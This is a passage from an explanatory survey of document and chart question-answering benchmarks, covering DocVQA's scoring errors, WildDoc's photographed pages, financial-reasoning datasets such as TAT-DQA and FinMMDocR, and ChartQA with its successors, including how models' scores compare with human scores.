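The corrections are also large enough to affect rankings. The official scoring put InternVL3-8B ahead of Llama-3.2-11B on DocVQA, by 93.3 to 91.9. After the audit, Llama was ahead by 94.8 to 94.6. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Across seven seemingly harmless changes to the instructions or format, InternVL3-8B's score fell by 6.8 points on average and that of Google's Gemma3-12B by 16.8. One-point gaps between models tested with different prompts are therefore almost meaningless.

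The reference answers also contain mistakes, though there is little evidence of how many. Mathew and colleagues printed one among their example questions. An order form from the tobacco company RJR tells staff to "write RJR in the name area" if RJR is to warehouse the goods. The reference answer is "write to RJR", which neither copies the form's wording nor keeps its meaning. A model that answered "write RJR in the name area" would score 0.

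The 18 doubtful answers that LandingAI set aside affect about 0.3 per cent of the validation questions. Its online gallery, *DocVQA Challenge*, shows them beside its system's errors so readers can judge them. If LandingAI checked only the questions its system got wrong, the true number of doubtful answers could be higher.

Models may also have trained on the questions. The copy of DocVQA on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, includes answers to the training and validation questions but not the test questions. Training on the training split is legitimate, and it raised BERT's accuracy by 17.5 points in the original experiments. The rules on IAPR's *ICDAR 2021 COMPETITION* page allowed extra training data but prohibited training on the validation set.

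That prohibition matters because some developers report validation scores, as the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) does. Anyone who collects training data from the web could accidentally pick up the validation answers.

Evidence of a leak from the test set is much weaker. In the online post *DocVQA Test Set Data Validation Inquiry*, Ryoo72 pointed out that another public dataset included answers to the test questions, although the organisers had never released any. Nobody replied. A model could have generated those answers, so the post does not establish that the official answers leaked.

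### WildDoc: the same questions on photographed pages

DocVQA uses clean scans, but many people now give models pictures taken with a phone. Wang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, built WildDoc to measure how much this difference matters. They printed pages from DocVQA, ChartQA and a table benchmark called TableVQA-Bench, then photographed them with various devices. They kept the original questions and answers, so a model's score on the photographs can be compared directly with its score on the original images.

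The collection has more than 12,000 photographs, four of each document. The photographers worked indoors and outdoors, in good and poor light, with and without flash, and from different angles. They also creased, wrinkled and bent the paper. Some pictures have shadows, blur or overexposure, and others show a page on a screen. Inspectors rejected any picture with part of the document missing, then checked that the rest still contained the answers.

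On 1,000 questions from the DocVQA part, people answered 97.2 per cent correctly from the photographs, compared with 98.1 per cent from the original scans. The photographs still contained the information needed to answer, so a large drop in a model's score reflects a weakness in the model.

Besides the usual scores, WildDoc has a consistency score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly from all four photographs. If *c<sub>ik</sub>* is 1 when the answer to question *i* from photograph *k* is right and 0 when it is wrong, then for *N* questions

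$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i1}\,c_{i2}\,c_{i3}\,c_{i4}$$

On the DocVQA part, every model lost more than 10 points, and models that had looked equally good moved far apart.

| Model | Original scans | Photographs | Drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 11.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 15.2 | 63.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 96.9 | 77.3 | 19.6 | 57.3 |
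| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 95.4 | 69.5 | 25.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 28.3 | 39.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 41.1 | 25.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2.5 had the same original score, 95.4, but were 15 points apart on photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the lowest original scores in the table but the highest score on photographs. The DocVQA ranking would have been misleading for someone choosing a model to read photographed receipts.

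The consistency scores are low, but higher than they would be if the results for each photograph were independent. With a 54.3 per cent chance of success on each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then get all four right only about 9 per cent of the time, but it did so 25.9 per cent of the time. Its failures therefore cluster on particular questions, while it answers others correctly under all four sets of conditions.

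Damage to the paper lowered scores the most. Wrinkles, creases and bends each took about 34 points off GPT-4o's score and about 20 off Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, while photographing a screen took less than 10 off either model's. In one example, Qwen joined cells from different rows of a table. Wang and colleagues suggest that models perform better on screen photographs because developers have more training images of that kind.

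Given these drops, most of the original scores probably came from reading. Creasing the paper would make little difference to a model that had simply memorised the answers to DocVQA's questions, because it would not need to read the page.

WildDoc has limits too. Its documents all come from older benchmarks and are all in English. A photograph of a printed scan also differs slightly from a photograph of the original letter, because it adds new damage on top of the detail lost in scanning. The print-and-photograph method has nevertheless spread, and *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) applies it to converting whole pages into structured text.

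By August 2026 the best result on the DocVQA part had risen considerably. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *DocIntent* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.8, with a consistency of 88.0. But GPT-5.2 scored 66.1 with a consistency of 37.6, close to GPT-4o's results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.4. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 82.5.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether repairing the photograph helps. In their system, the model first decides whether it can answer from the original photograph. If it can't, it chooses a tool, such as one that removes blur or flattens a curved page. It then compares the result with the previous version and undoes any change that made the relevant text harder to read. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 66.1 to 76.7, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 1.3 points. A good part of GPT-5.2's loss therefore came from image defects that ordinary software can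 repair.

Running all five restoration tools on every image lowered Gemini's average score across documents, charts and tables from 83.0 to about 79, because the tools sometimes distort the text they are meant to clean. Photographed charts remained the hardest part of WildDoc for Gemini, which answered 66.7 per cent of those questions correctly without repairs and 67.7 per cent with selective repairs.

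## VisualMRC, InfographicVQA and TAT-DQA: answers that must be composed or calculated

Unlike DocVQA, three datasets released in 2021 and 2022 do not require answers to be copied from the page. VisualMRC requires full-sentence answers about web pages, InfographicVQA adds counting and arithmetic over infographics, and TAT-DQA involves calculations from financial reports. The more recent FinMMDocR benchmark involves much longer calculations over whole financial documents.

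| Dataset | Documents | Questions | Best early model | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualMRC | 10,197 web-page images | 30,562 | 55.2 | 57.9 | ROUGE-L × 100 |
| InfographicVQA | 5,485 infographics | 30,035 | 61.2 | 98.0 | ANLS × 100 |
| TAT-DQA | 2,758 extracts from financial reports | 16,558 | 41.5 | 84.1 | Exact match (%) |
| FinMMDocR | 837 financial documents | 1,200 | 58.0 | – | Accuracy within 0.2% (%) |

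The measures differ, so the scores are not comparable from one row to the next.

### VisualMRC: full sentences about web pages

*VisualMRC* (Tanaka, Nishida and Yoshida, 2021) started with 5,599 screenshots of pages from 35 web domains, collected between January and March 2020. Crowdworkers drew boxes around the parts suitable for questions. Each part had to contain at least three full sentences and no handwriting, and preferably no more than two or three paragraphs. The 10,197 resulting images are therefore mostly short excerpts from web pages.

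Other workers then marked the regions in each image and assigned each region one of nine labels: heading, subtitle or byline, paragraph, picture, caption, list, data, sub-data and other. "Data" covers tables, charts and similar figures, and "sub-data" is the text inside them. A further 495 workers wrote three questions per image, answered them in their own words and marked the regions each answer depended on. The answers average 9.5 words, compared with 2.4 for DocVQA by the same count.

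The team split the data by web domain, so no test image comes from a site used in training, unlike in DocVQA, whose images all come from a single archive.

One question is about the percentage of Roman Catholics in Cape Verde. The reference answer is "the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is 77.3%", and the figure is in the first row of a table. T5, a language model that received only the page's words, answered "percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is less than 1 percent", a figure taken from elsewhere on the page. LayoutT5, the team's extended version of T5, gave the reference answer word for word.

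T5 and a similar model, BART, had already learned to write sentences from large collections of text. Tanaka and colleagues wanted to add layout information without losing that ability. They put a marker with each region's label before its words. They also added each word's region type, position in the image and visual appearance to its numerical representation. During training, the model also had to predict which words on the page would appear in the answer.

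These additions raised T5's CIDEr score from 318.6 to 335.9 when the models received regions marked by people. The score rose much more on questions about text in tables and charts (from 236.3 to 315.8) than on questions about paragraphs (from 328.1 to 340.9). Layout seems to matter most when the text isn't written in sentences.

LayoutT5 scored 317.9 when it had to find the regions itself, and 292.8 when it read the page without dividing it into regions. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the second drop to the OCR program, which often read multi-column pages in the wrong order.

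For the human comparison, one worker answered 3,000 test questions and another checked the answers. People scored 39.6 on BLEU-4, below the 42.1 of a larger LayoutT5, but they beat the models on every other measure. Their ROUGE-L was only 57.9 even though the second worker had approved the answers, so most of the missing points probably reflect differences in wording. A model's closeness to the human score is therefore a poor guide to how often it is right.

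On the Cape Verde question, T5's wrong answer shares eight words with the reference in the same order, which gives it a ROUGE-L of about 0.73, well above the human average. The bare answer "77.3%" is correct but would score only 0.18.

Because the answers tend to repeat the question, a model can also score points without seeing the page. A version of T5 given only the question had a BLEU-4 of 20.0, almost half of LayoutT5's 43.4. Their BERTScores were even closer, at 87.5 and 90.8.

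Only 44.8 per cent of the images in VisualMRC contain a picture or a data region. The models were also weak on graphics. For example, LayoutT5 answered yellow instead of green when asked for the colour of "economy" in a diagram.

### InfographicVQA: counting and arithmetic over graphics

InfographicVQA came out of the DocVQA competitions. According to Tito, Mathew and colleagues (2021) in *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering*, most of the leading systems in the 2020 contest ran OCR and then worked from the text alone. This was enough to score well overall, but the systems did worse on graphics, handwriting and layout. For the next contest the organisers chose infographics, which combine short pieces of text with numbers, icons, maps and charts.

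Mathew, Bagal and colleagues (2022) found the images for *InfographicVQA* by searching the web for "infographics". They kept 5,485 images from 2,594 web domains, so the designs vary widely. A small group of hired annotators wrote the questions and answers. In a second round, workers answered the validation and test questions again, flagged any that had no answer, and labelled each question by where its answer came from, what evidence it used and what operation it required.

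An answer in InfographicVQA can be a piece of text from the image, a piece of text from the question, a list of such pieces, or a number that the reader has to work out. Annotators could write an answer that didn't appear in the image or question only if it was a number. Numbers are short and leave little room for variation, so this rule avoids the scoring problems of VisualMRC. The scoring program accepts list items in any order.

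One question about an infographic comparing delivery companies in Canada is "How many companies have more than 10K delivery workers?" To get the answer, 2, a model has to find each company's figure, compare it with 10,000 and count the companies above it. Another question about the same image is whether Canada Post or Amazon has better coverage in Toronto, so the answer appears in the question.

For about 70 per cent of the validation and test questions, a model can copy the answer from the image as one piece of text. Mathew and colleagues show the numbers of questions that need counting, sorting and arithmetic only as bars on a chart. The chart's scale is marked up to 400, and the validation split has 2,801 questions, so each operation seems to apply to roughly one question in seven at most. Some questions need more than one operation.

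Two volunteers scored 0.980 on ANLS. Applica.ai's TILT model won the competition with 0.612, and the runner-up scored 0.385. TILT generates its answers, so it can produce a number that appears nowhere in the image. The organisers' LayoutLM model scored 0.272. It could only copy a single piece of text, so it could not answer about 30 per cent of the questions.

All the systems did worst on questions that required an operation. One team wrote rules by hand to address this, covering cases such as sums and inverse percentages, but its system finished fourth out of six, with a score of 0.285.

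ANLS can give the same numerical error different scores depending on whether the answer includes a percent sign. For a question about the percentage of Americans who are online, the accepted answers are "90%" and "90". A model that answers "80" scores 0 because half of the characters are wrong, while one that answers "80%" scores 0.67 because only one character in three is wrong.

By 2026 the best systems scored about 91 on InfographicVQA, according to Llabrés and colleagues, who call this near saturation and object that the benchmark still consists largely of copying. That score is still seven points below the human one, whereas the gap on DocVQA has closed. It could also hide a considerable weakness, because a system would score 91 if it correctly answered every question that requires copying a single piece of text but only 70 per cent of the others.

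### TAT-DQA: calculations from tables and text

TAT-DQA makes calculation a much larger part of the test. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Complex Document Understanding By Discrete Reasoning*, took pages from 182 company financial reports, most dated between 2018 and 2020. Each document is an extract of one to three pages with at least one table and some text. About 11 per cent have more than one page.

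Most of TAT-DQA's questions come from TAT-QA, an earlier dataset of questions that finance experts wrote about tables and related paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues removed some questions that contained errors and had experts add more. The 16,558 questions fall into four types.

| Answer type | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of text | 7,141 | 43.1% |
| Several pieces of text | 2,082 | 12.6% |
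| A count | 377 | 2.3% |
| The result of arithmetic | 6,958 | 42.0% |

For counting and arithmetic questions, TAT-DQA stores the working as well as the answer. One question is "What was the total cost in Wireless including spectrum license fee in 2019?" The stored working is 1,320 + 1,731 = 3,051, the scale is millions, and the answer is 3,051,000,000. A model has to find both numbers among many others, choose the right operation, and identify the scale. If it gets the sum right but gives the scale as thousands, it scores 0.

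The team's own model, MHST, first predicts which of the four types the answer belongs to. For arithmetic, it then selects the relevant numbers from the page, builds a formula from them and predicts the scale. It got 41.5 per cent of test answers exactly right, compared with 33.7 per cent for the better of two older models and 84.1 per cent for finance experts.

MHST did almost as well without the page image, at 39.8 per cent. But each image was only 224 by 224 pixels, far too small for a page of around 500 words to be legible, and the model already had the position of every word from the extracted text. The result therefore doesn't show that images are unimportant for financial reports.

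Finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty of TAT-DQA. In TAT-QA, people had already picked out one clean table and its accompanying paragraphs. The text-only MHST scored 63.6 per cent on TAT-QA, 24 points more than on TAT-DQA's full pages. The two test sets are not identical, but most of their questions have the same origin, so a good part of the gap probably comes from the raw pages.

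Zhu and colleagues conclude from their F1 scores that MHST was weakest at arithmetic. F1 gives partial credit for text but not for numbers, which puts arithmetic at a disadvantage. On exact match, MHST got 42.7 per cent of arithmetic questions right and 41.1 per cent of questions that required copying one piece of text.

The team also examined 100 of MHST's errors by hand. In 30, the model had found the right passage but started or stopped copying at the wrong word, for example answering "using valuation" instead of "using valuation techniques". In 34, it had selected the right numbers but built the wrong formula, and more than half of those results had the wrong sign. When asked for the change in raw materials between 2018 and 2019, it subtracted the later figure from the earlier one and reported a rise of 8,346 instead of a fall. Another 25 errors came from selecting the wrong text or numbers,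 and 4 from the wrong scale.

Scores rose quickly after that. In *Doc2SoarGraph*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a model that beat MHST by 17.73 points on exact match and ChatGPT by 6.49. Given MHST's original score of 41.5 per cent, this implies about 59 per cent for the new model and 53 per cent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, had therefore overtaken the previous year's specialised system, though both newer results were still at least 25 points below the experts.

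### FinMMDocR: eleven steps over fifty pages

TAT-DQA's sample question requires one addition. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) contains problems that take an average of 11 steps, 5.3 to extract information and 5.7 to calculate with it. Its documents average 50.8 pages, and 65.0 per cent of the problems need evidence from more than one page. Tang and colleagues presented the benchmark at AAAI, a large AI conference, and published the paper in its proceedings in March 2026.

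Half of the 1,200 problems are in English and half in Chinese. The English ones come from DocMath-Eval, an older test that supplied documents as text. The team found the original files, turned the pages into images and removed the text. For the Chinese half, two language models helped to draft problems from research reports, and finance students and certified analysts checked them. Of the 759 drafts, the team discarded 159 and changed 494 of the remaining 600, usually because the evidence was wrong.

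One problem concerns the prescription-drug business of the Chinese company Hua Run San Jiu. It asks how much more gross profit the business would have made in 2023 if it had kept its profit margin from 2019. A table gives revenue of 5,220.4 million yuan and a margin of 52.1 per cent for 2023, and a figure elsewhere in the report gives 80 per cent for 2019. The answer is

$$5220.4 \times (0.80 - 0.521) = 1456.49 \text{ million yuan}$$

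An answer may differ from the reference by at most 0.2 per cent, or about 2.9 million yuan here. A model that read the 2019 margin as 79 per cent would get 1,404.29, which is 3.6 per cent too low. That answer would fail, though it would pass under ChartQA's usual tolerance of 5 per cent.

The paper's appendix prints this problem and eleven others with solutions written as short computer programs. Four of the twelve have the wrong answer underneath because the answers were swapped. The programs give sensible results, so this may be a printing mistake rather than a fault in the dataset.

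OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored highest, with 58.0 per cent from page images, and was the only model that did better from images than from OCR text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 27.4 per cent from images and 53.8 per cent from text, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.0 and 48.6. The team combined pages in different ways for different models and reduced the resolution for some, so the image scores partly depend on this preparation. Tang and colleagues conclude that models are well behind human experts, but their table of results includes no human score.

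A model that scores 58 per cent may still be good at each step. If every problem had 11 steps and a model got each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 11 right in 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or about 57 per cent, of cases.

The team examined 100 of o4-mini-high's failures and found mistakes in locating or extracting information in 78, in choosing formulas or reasoning in 44, in understanding the scenario in 33, and in calculation in 5. Some failures fell into more than one category. Calculation errors were rare partly because models answered by writing a program, and a computer then did the arithmetic.

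The 58.0 per cent figure is for models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. *FinDocMRE* (2026), a separate test of reasoning over financial documents, gives some idea of progress. Across six of its categories, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58.2 and 66.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 between 55.3 and 63.9, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 37.2 and 59.0. The questions and scoring are different, so these results don't show how the models would score on FinMMDocR, but they suggest that long financial documents were still difficult for leading models in the spring of 2026.

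### Where a wrong answer came from

A final answer often doesn't show what went wrong. If a model answers 2,961 million to TAT-DQA's question about wireless costs, it may have misread 1,320 as 1,230 and added correctly, or it may have read both numbers correctly and added them incorrectly. It scores 0 either way. A right answer can also hide errors. On the infographic about delivery companies, a model that overlooks one large company and wrongly includes a small one will still get the correct count of two.

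These datasets contain much of the information needed to tell such cases apart. VisualMRC records the regions behind each answer, TAT-DQA includes the calculation steps, and FinMMDocR has both evidence pages and complete solutions. Their headline scores use none of this information, so the researchers had to sort through failures by hand to find the causes. Benchmarks that test reading and reasoning separately came later.

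Each dataset also covers only one kind of document. A model could therefore score well on infographics without being able to follow a figure from a table into the notes of an annual report, or calculate well from annual reports without being able to read a map.

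## ChartQA and the chart benchmarks that followed

A chart often omits the numbers behind it, so a reader has to work them out from the height of a bar or the position of a point. ChartQA, published in 2022, became the usual test of this skill, and leading models reached about 90 per cent on it within a few years. CharXiv, ChartQAPro, ChartMuseum and LongChart VQA each try to fix an omission in ChartQA or something it made too easy.

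### From marks to an answer

Charts represent data with marks, such as bars, lines, points and slices. One ChartQA question about a chart with two lines is "Which year has the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy?" A model has to match the points on both lines to years on the horizontal axis and values on the vertical axis. It then subtracts one value from the other for each year and picks the year with the largest difference, 2015. For a question about only one of the opinions, the model would also have to use the legend or a label to identify its line.

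If the chart prints no values, the model has to estimate them. Suppose the axis marks for the values *v*<sub>0</sub> and *v*<sub>1</sub> are at heights *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub>. On an ordinary, evenly spaced axis, a point at height *y* has the value

$$v = v_0 + \frac{y - y_0}{y_1 - y_0}\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

If 0 is at the bottom of the plot and 100 is 300 pixels above it, a point 180 pixels up has a value of 60.

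Small errors in reading a chart can become large ones after a calculation. If the true values are 60 and 50 and a model reads 62 and 49, both readings are within ChartQA's 5 per cent tolerance, but their difference is 13 instead of 10, which is 30 per cent too high.

A person might skip the arithmetic and look for where the lines are furthest apart. ChartMuseum later tested whether models can do this.

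### ChartQA: two sets of questions

*ChartQA* uses bar, line and pie charts from the websites of the data company Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Its questions come in two sets.

| | Human-written | Machine-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 4,804 | 17,141 |
| Questions | 9,608 | 23,111 |
| Test questions | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Chart sources | All four | Statista |
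| Accuracy of the team's VisionTaPas model (%) | 29.6 | 61.4 |

Crowdworkers wrote two questions for each chart in the human-written set. The team asked for questions that needed at least two operations, such as a sum and a comparison, or that mentioned visual features, as in "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?"

For the other set, the team used T5, a language model trained on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia. T5 extracted possible answers from Statista's written summaries of its charts, then generated a question for each. The team discarded any question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table and removed the remaining invalid questions from the test split by hand.

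That filter explains much of the difference in difficulty. The answer to a machine-generated question is already in the table, so finding one value or label is usually enough. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 13 per cent were look-ups, while about 76 per cent needed several operations, such as counting the years in which poverty exceeded 11 per cent. ChartQA's overall score gives the two sets equal weight, so a model that scores 90 per cent overall could score 100 per cent on the machine-generated questions and 80 per cent on the human-written ones.

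In 2022, systems mostly worked from a table of the chart's data. ChartQA tested them with the original table and with one that software had extracted from the image.

| Model | Original table (%) | Extracted table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | 61.8 | 45.5 |
| T5 | 59.8 | 41.0 |
| VL-T5 | 59.1 | 41.6 |
| TaPas | 51.8 | 41.3 |

Extraction errors lowered each model's score by 10 to 19 points. Yet even with the original table, the best model got 38 per cent of the questions wrong, so recovering the data was only part of the problem. One question required adding two numbers and subtracting the result from a third, but VisionTaPas only subtracted one number from another. VL-T5, which adds image features to T5, scored about the same as T5.

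ChartQA reports no human score. When a second crowdworker answered the human-written questions, the two answers matched exactly in 61 per cent of cases. In a sample of 500, agreement was 79 per cent after the team allowed for typing errors and variants such as "3$" and "3 dollars". The team settled the disagreements by hand.

Scores are now much higher. In June 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the *ChartQA* page of the tracking website LLM Stats with 90.8 per cent, followed by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 90.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 89.5. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, which suggests developers of newer models have largely stopped reporting ChartQA scores.

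### Reading the labels instead of the chart

Most ChartQA charts have values printed on them, according to *ChartQAPro*. If a bar is labeled "37", a model can give its value without looking at the bar's height.

*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model could answer ChartQA questions from text alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote down the titles, labels and printed values on each chart without seeing the question. It could also note colours but was not allowed to estimate values. It then answered the questions from these notes, without the image, and scored 74.1 per cent, compared with 87.4 per cent when it had the image.

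A model could therefore earn most of its ChartQA score without judging the length of a bar or the slope of a line. The 13-point difference suggests that some questions depend on these features, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude ignores them when it has the image. On ChartMuseum's questions, the same change lowered Claude's score from 61.3 to 15.2 per cent.

One way to prevent this is to leave printed values off the charts. According to *ChartAgent*, more than 75 per cent of the charts in ChartBench, a 2023 collection with 42 chart subtypes, have none.

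### Whether the scores carried over

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who built CharXiv, tested whether models could repeat their good scores on slightly different material. They took 174 questions from ChartQA and two older benchmarks of computer-drawn charts, DVQA and FigureQA, and made two modified versions. One kept the charts but used new questions that departed from the usual templates. The other kept the types of question but used charts from scientific papers that looked about equally complex.

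Proprietary models scored about the same on the original and both new versions, but most open models did much worse on the new ones. SPHINX V2 had the largest drop, from 63.2 to 28.7 per cent when the questions changed. The open models had trained on questions from DVQA and ChartQA, so they had probably learned the style of those benchmarks. If the new versions had just been harder, the proprietary models should have lost points too.

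With only 174 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, too small to explain SPHINX's drop. But the sample combines three benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much ChartQA alone inflated the scores.

Proprietary models do worse on charts without text. Tang and colleagues drew sets of up to nine unlabelled plots, either side by side or overlaid, and asked questions such as which ones had a long tail on the left. For histograms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of plots increased, while human accuracy hardly changed. The human participants were members of the research team, so they may have been unusually good at the task.

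WildDoc's photographs of ChartQA charts were also difficult for models, but they partly test how well a model copes with damaged pages.

The claim that ChartQA overstated chart understanding is therefore strongest for open models trained on similar questions, because small changes lowered their scores. The leading proprietary models could answer ChartQA's questions, but much of the task was reading text.

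### Four later benchmarks

The table gives accuracy in per cent. CharXiv has separate scores for describing a chart and reasoning about it. A dash means no later score is known.

| Benchmark | Charts | Questions | People | Best at release | Latest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, descriptive | 2,323 | 9,292 | 92.1 | 84.5 | – |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 2,323 | 2,323 | 80.5 | 47.1 | 93.5 |
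| ChartQAPro | 1,341 | 1,948 | 85.0 | 55.8 | – |
| ChartMuseum | 928 | 1,162 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| LongChart VQA | 557 | 2,876 | 83.1 | 85.8 | – |

### CharXiv: charts from scientific papers

CharXiv's charts come from arXiv preprints in eight subjects, posted between 2020 and 2023. To keep the collection varied, graduate students looked at ten candidates at a time and chose one that differed from those they had already picked. Many of the charts have several panels or combine different types of chart.

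Each chart has four descriptive questions, such as what an axis label is or how many ticks have labels, based on 19 templates. One of the four has no answer. Each chart also has one reasoning question, which a student wrote or adapted from suggestions by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The reasoning questions require comparison or calculation but no expert knowledge of the subject.

Separating descriptive questions from reasoning questions helps to locate a model's weaknesses. GPT-4o, the best model when the benchmark was released, was within 8 points of people on descriptive questions but 33 points behind on reasoning. Some descriptive questions were also surprisingly hard for models. People correctly counted the labelled ticks on both axes 92.9 per cent of the time, against 59.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 5.8 per cent for InternVL Chat V1.5, the best open model overall.

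Models have since passed the human score of 80.5 per cent on reasoning. The personal website jc-aiwiki lists 88.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without tools and 93.5 per cent with them. Passing the human score doesn't necessarily mean a model reads charts better than a careful person, because Wang and colleagues suspect that grading errors and participants' slips lowered that score.

High scores on CharXiv may not fully carry over to new questions. The company Mercor tested models on the original benchmark and on its own extension. In August 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 at 94.6 per cent on the original and 82.7 per cent on the extension. The three other models tested on both scored 9 to 11 points lower on the extension.

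Mercor doesn't explain how it wrote the additional questions, so they may simply be harder. There also seem to be only 150 of them, judging by Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. If the extended score covers just those, its margin of error is about 6 points, which makes differences between the leading models impossible to interpret.

### ChartQAPro: more kinds of chart and question

ChartQAPro addresses ChartQA's narrow range with charts from 157 sources, including 258 dashboards and 190 infographics. In the paper's numerical comparison, its images differed from one another about twice as much, on average, as those in ChartQA or CharXiv.

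The benchmark has 1,081 questions that require calculation or visual reasoning. It also has multiple-choice questions, conversations in which each question builds on the last, claims to check, and hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if a trend continued. Some questions have no answer in the chart. The researchers wrote sample questions and used GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to produce more, then removed the easy ones and rewrote any that were unclear.

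Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5 per cent on ChartQA but 55.8 on ChartQAPro. The drop doesn't establish that ChartQA inflated its score, because the charts, the questions and parts of the scoring rule all changed. On ChartQAPro, Claude scored 55.8 per cent when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and 43.6 when it had to answer directly.

The human score of 85.0 is slightly too high to compare fairly with the models' scores. It is a simple average across the five question types, whereas the models' scores weight each type by its number of questions. Weighted the same way, the human score would be about 84. People scored lowest on hypothetical questions, at 70.4 per cent, probably because those answers depend partly on judgement.

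In a sample of 150 errors, the main problem for proprietary models was misreading values, especially on charts that were crowded or had no printed values. Open models also struggled with calculations and often failed to follow the instructions.

### ChartMuseum: questions that require looking

ChartMuseum is designed so that a model can't answer its questions by turning the chart into text. Thirteen computer scientists wrote the questions without help from language models, using charts from 184 websites. Each question took about 20 minutes to write and check. It had to have at least four possible answers, so that guessing would produce a low score.

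ChartMuseum also avoids questions that require estimates. When a chart has no printed values, the question calls for a comparison with one clear answer, so the benchmark doesn't need ChartQA's 5 per cent tolerance.

The questions are sorted by the kind of reasoning they require. In the 1,000-question test split, 510 are easiest to answer visually, for example by following a line or comparing areas. Another 123 depend almost entirely on text, 133 need both text and visual judgement, and 234 can be answered with either.

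Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at release, scored 87.8 per cent on the text questions but only 53.3 per cent on the visual ones. People answered 56 of 57 visual questions correctly. The human scores come from majority votes among three people, so one person alone might do somewhat worse, but the difference between people and the model is still very large.

Tang and colleagues examined 50 errors from Gemini and 50 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving out the text questions. Mistakes in textual reasoning, including arithmetic, appeared in only 2 per cent of Gemini's errors and 6 per cent of Claude's. More often, the models chose the wrong symbol or compared marks incorrectly. Claude missed the visual shortcut in 16 per cent of its errors, often by trying to work out exact values when the question only required looking at the chart. Letting Claude reason for longer raised its overall score by just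 1.4 points.

Later models did not immediately improve on this. In June 2026 the official ChartMuseum leaderboard had GPT-5-mini in first place with 63.3 per cent, only 0.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard listed none of the leading models from 2026. Wizwand's *ChartMuseum* page gives a higher score of 73.2 per cent but doesn't name the model.

Chartography, a separate test from the data company Surge AI, gives a better idea of what current models can do. It covers specialist charts such as survival curves, contour maps and the candlestick charts that traders use. Unlike ChartMuseum, it also requires knowledge of how to interpret these charts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.3. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.0, so models are improving quickly.

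### LongChart VQA: many questions over several charts

*LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes many questions about each group of charts. In the main part of the benchmark, the average group has 6.5 charts and 31.2 questions.

The charts are artificial. For each group, the researchers map how quantities such as GDP, inflation and a price index depend on one another. A language model then generates data for the independent quantities, and a program calculates the others. This keeps the charts consistent and gives each question a definite answer. It also lets the team count the computation steps, or "hops", each question requires, from 0 to 8.

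Models answered the questions under two conditions. In one, they received charts of the intermediate quantities as well as the original data, so they could, for example, read a year-on-year change directly from a chart. In the other, they received only the charts needed for the calculations and had to work out everything themselves. On questions with five steps, average accuracy was 53.7 per cent with the extra charts and 33.8 per cent without them. On questions with more than six steps, it was 46.1 per cent with them and 15.3 per cent without.

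These difficult questions have little effect on the overall score, because the average question requires only 1.4 steps. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 85.8 per cent with the extra charts, slightly above the human score of 83.1 per cent. Without the extra charts, it scored 81.2 per cent.

Even the 81.2 is probably too high. Of the benchmark's 2,876 questions, 1,722 belong to a robustness test, which appears to repeat 287 questions, each with six altered versions of its chart. On the other 1,154 questions, Doubao scored 84.2 per cent with the extra charts but 70.6 without them.

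The robustness results without the extra charts are also hard to believe. Doubao scored 17 to 21 points higher on altered charts, including blurred and compressed ones, than on the originals. Blurring is unlikely to make a chart that much easier to read, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. With the extra charts, the alterations lowered Doubao's score by less than 3 points.

Xiao and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so their results don't show how well the leading models of August 2026 could do. When they also asked models to draw a box around the part of the chart that supported each answer, the best accuracy fell from 85.5 to 57.6 per cent. Many of the boxes were in the wrong place or covered the whole plot.

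### What a chart on its own leaves out

In these benchmarks, the model receives the right chart or a small group of charts, whereas someone reading an annual report first has to find the chart, perhaps among dozens of pages. The reader may also need a caption explaining that the figures exclude one region, or a footnote about a change in how the company counts its customers. CharXiv deliberately avoids questions that depend on captions or surrounding text, so a perfect score would not show that a model notices such a footnote.

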